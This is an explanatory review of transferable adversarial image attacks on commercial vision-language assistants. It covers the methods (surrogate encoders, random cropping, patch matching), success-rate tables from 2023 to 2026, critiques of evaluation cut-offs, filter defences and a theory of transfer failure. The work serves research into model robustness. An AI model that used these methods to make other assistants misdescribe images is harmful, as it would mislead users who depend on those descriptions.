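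maximise the average over i of cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(z) ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The cosine of two representations is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an encoder gives a photograph of a panda the representation (1, 0) and a photograph of a dog (0, 1). If the perturbation moves the panda's representation to (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with the dog rises from 0 to 0.8 and its cosine with the original panda falls from 1 to 0.6, although a person still sees a panda. An untargeted attack only pushes the representation away from the original.

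Both versions depend on the assistant's own encoder responding to the perturbation as the open encoders do, but they don't require a list of classes or a copy of the assistant's language model.

### Google's Bard in 2023

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested the untargeted version on Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Using three open encoders as surrogates, they altered 100 photographs from the 2017 contest by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, then asked Bard to describe the altered images. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard misidentified the main object. Mistakes about colour, background or the number of objects did not count.

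They later gave the same images to three other assistants.

| Assistant | Main object wrong | Image rejected | Main object wrong before alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 4% |

Bard described a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face, and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese assistant, mistook a cup of coffee for a watch. Images that fooled Bard when the researchers used the request "Describe this image" also fooled it when they worded the request differently.

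Refusals make these rates hard to compare. Bing Chat detected noise in 30 of the images and refused to describe them. It described the other 70 and got 26 of them (37%) wrong. Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's higher rate to its tendency to give vague descriptions where Bing Chat refused. A vague description doesn't necessarily name a wrong object, so some of the 45% may not meet their definition of success. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which also tested Bard, avoids this problem by counting misdescription, blindness and refusal separately.

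Using several surrogate encoders helped, as it had with ordinary classifiers, but the evidence is limited. In a test on 20 photographs, no single encoder fooled Bard more than once, pairs succeeded two or three times, and all three together succeeded four times.

Dong and colleagues also tried attacking complete open vision-language models to make them produce a chosen sentence. The resulting images fooled Bard only 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that different systems have similar image encoders but very different language models.

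### The claim of over 90%

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make AI assistants give specific wrong descriptions of images. In the paper's full title, they claim a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Their method, M-Attack, changes an image to bring its representation in three versions of CLIP closer to that of a target picture. At each step, it compares a random crop of the image, enlarged to full size, with the target.

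Cropping, like the random resizing used in attacks on classifiers, is an input transformation meant to improve transfer. When the researchers matched whole images instead, they got the closest match on the surrogates but the worst transfer. With cropping, many different parts of the image have to resemble the target, and the perturbation picks up recognisable details of the target's main objects.

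The main test used 100 photographs from the 2017 contest, again with a budget of 16 levels. Li and colleagues judged the answers in two ways:

- **Similarity.** The assistant described both the altered image and the target picture. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as success.
- **Keywords.** The researchers labelled each target picture with several keywords, and GPT-4o checked which of them, or words of similar meaning, appeared in the assistant's description of the altered image.

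If the keywords are "kid", "eating" and "cake", the answer "a child sitting at a table" matches one of the three. It passes a test that requires a quarter of the keywords but fails one that requires half.

| Assistant | Similarity above 0.3 | A quarter of keywords | Half of keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
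| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

Only the first column supports the title, and only for OpenAI's models. The instructions to the judge define a score between 0.3 and 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", with the same general theme. Descriptions of the same subject start at 0.5. Results on a larger set of 1,000 images show how much the cut-off matters:

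| Cut-off for similarity | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

For GPT-4o, about a quarter of the images passed at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. The attack still clearly works on GPT-4o, since chance matches are rare. AttackVLM, an older attack that mostly fails, scored no more than 2% on similarity and 9% on the loosest keyword test. But "GPT-4o described the target's subject 61% of the time" is a fairer summary than the paper's title.

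Even that figure may include answers that mention both pictures. The judge is instructed not to lower the score much for extra information that doesn't contradict the other description. An assistant that reports a panda with a faint dog in the background could therefore count as fooled, although it has not mistaken the panda for anything else.

Targeted tests can understate an attack's effect because they count vague answers as failures, even though the perturbation has stopped the assistant from giving a useful description. When older attacks failed, the assistants often called the images blurry or abstract. Li and colleagues put the share of such answers at around 20%, but their figures range from 6% for one attack on GPT-4o to 76% for one on Gemini.

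The success rate also depends on the perturbation budget. At the 0.3 cut-off, it was 82% for GPT-4o, 46% for Gemini 2.0 and 5% for Claude 3.5 with a budget of 8 levels. With 4 levels, it fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

The choice of surrogates explains part of the difference between assistants. Leaving out the CLIP version that divides images into the largest patches reduced the attack's success rate from 26% to 3% against Claude 3.5, but only from 95% to 91% against GPT-4o. Leaving out another version, trained on a different collection of images, lowered the rate most against GPT-4o and Gemini. Claude may therefore have been fooled less often because these surrogates were a poor match for its encoder, rather than because it was harder to fool in general.

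Reasoning didn't protect the models either. The rate for o1 was almost the same as for GPT-4o, and a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 did about as badly as the ordinary one. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works only on text, after the same image components used in ordinary models have processed the picture.

### Tests on assistants from 2026

Jia and colleagues repeated M-Attack on newer assistants, using 1,000 image pairs, the same budget of 16 levels and a cut-off of 0.5. They also tested MPCAttack, a later method that combines several types of encoder, and their own attack, IAU-FOA. All three attacks used the same five surrogates.

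IAU-FOA matches the images in parts as well as overall. It groups small patches of each image, pairs each group with its closest counterpart in the target, and gives less weight to pairs that match poorly. It also varies the brightness and colour balance during the attack, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact version of the image.

| Assistant | M-Attack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
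| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not tested | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Not tested | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
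| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not tested | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The ranking of companies by vulnerability has changed since 2025. At this cut-off, M-Attack had succeeded against Claude 3.5 only 5.5% of the time, but it succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 more than half the time. Its success rate against OpenAI's models fell from 61.4% for GPT-4o to 28.5% for GPT-5.5. The two extra surrogates may explain some of the rise against Claude but are unlikely to explain the fall against GPT. An assistant may resist one year's attacks only because its encoder differs from the surrogates used that year.

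The tests of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash took place in August 2026. No success rates appear to have been published yet for the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families. Opus 5 is the only Claude 5 model in the table.

The August results are also the fairest test of IAU-FOA, because Jia and colleagues chose three of its settings by trying different values on the other six assistants. The attack averaged 75.0% on those six and 66.7% on the five not used for tuning. The newer models may also be harder to fool, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

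Jia and colleagues asked for descriptions of no more than 25 words, which probably also helped the attacks because it leaves an assistant little room to mention strange textures or a second, conflicting object.

Other teams report similar results on some of these models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% for Claude 4.6 and 76.5% for Claude 4.7. The older methods now achieve almost nothing. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four of them, including the optimisation method that Dong and colleagues used on Bard, scored 0% against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. That test used a cut-off of 0.9, which even M-Attack had rarely passed in 2025, so the average similarity scores are more informative.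 For these three assistants, they were all below 0.06.

Most of these tests reach the models through programming interfaces. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that altered images can also mislead the ordinary browser versions. Assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered panda as a dog, and an altered pizza in terms of elephants. With an altered bird, the descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features, which shows that an attack can produce a description between the correct one and the attacker's target. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works.

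Filtering the image first gives partial protection. Jia and colleagues tested six filters against the IAU-FOA attack on 100 pairs of pictures. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time with no defence, 80.3% with JPEG compression, and 60.5% with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The best filter, a trained network called DISCO, lowered the success rate to 58.7%.

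### When transfer fails

An attack's success rate against one assistant is a poor guide to how well it will work against another, and the same is true of open models. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) finds that targeted examples transfer much better between models with similar image encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, than between other pairs. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) finds that good transfer from one model to another doesn't guarantee good transfer in the opposite direction, as Szegedy's team had found with digits.

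One likely reason is that models rely on different parts of a picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that the regions that matter most differ between encoders. They also differ between an encoder and LLaVA, a complete vision-language model, when LLaVA writes its answer. The paper then compares a map of where VT-Attack, an existing encoder-based attack, places its perturbation with a map of the regions that the text refers to. The overlap between the top fifth of patches on each map was 0.13, where 1 means identical regions. Two random choices of a fifth of the patches would score about 0.11, so the attack hardly targeted those regions.

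*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks overfit to the surrogate because they matched only its last-layer representation.

Jia and colleagues offer a proof that pairing corresponding parts of two images transfers better than matching every part of one equally with every part of the other. But they assume that bringing corresponding parts closer together on the surrogate also brings the image closer to the target on the assistant, and that other pairings don't help. They therefore assume most of what a theory of transfer would need to explain.

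In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested another kind of image attack, the image jailbreak, on more than 40 open models. The jailbreaks hardly transferred between models, except between very similar ones.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain such failures by where an attack acts. Suppose a model computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w holds the weights that turn that representation into an answer. A second model gives the same answer to every input, but its representation is a rotated version of the first model's, and its weights are rotated to match.

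If an attacker changes the input, both models respond identically, because they compute the same function. If the attacker instead adds a perturbation δ directly to the representation, the first model's answer changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. For example, if the representation has two numbers and w and δ are both (1, 0), the first answer changes by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (0, 1), so the second answer doesn't change.

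If the two models' representations each have H numbers and differ by a random rotation, the average size of the effect on the second model is about √(2/(πH)) times that on the first, or about 2.5% for H = 1,000. The effect is as likely to go in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the pixels transferred well, but perturbations of the internal layers mostly did not. The occasional exceptions came from the first layer, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

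They argue that an image acts like a perturbation inside the language model, because the model's real input is the text. The connecting layer converts the encoder's output differently in each model. When they compared open models just after this layer, no two had similar representations of the same images.

This seems to conflict with the high success rates on commercial assistants, since those attacks also use images. One possible explanation is that the two kinds of attack rely on different things transferring between models. If a perturbation makes the assistant's encoder respond as it would to a dog, the assistant's own connecting layer will pass on "dog" in whatever form its language model expects. This attack only requires the encoders to share features, which is plausible if they learned from similar pictures. The connecting layer doesn't help an attack that depends on the exact numbers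 reaching the language model. Dong and colleagues' results on Bard fit this account, because attacking encoders worked about twice as often as attacking complete models.

The account remains a conjecture, because Gupta and colleagues did not measure whether the vision-language models in their experiments misdescribed images. They also accept that real networks differ by more than a rotation. They tested only models that join a separate encoder to a language model, and systems that process images and text together from the start may behave differently.
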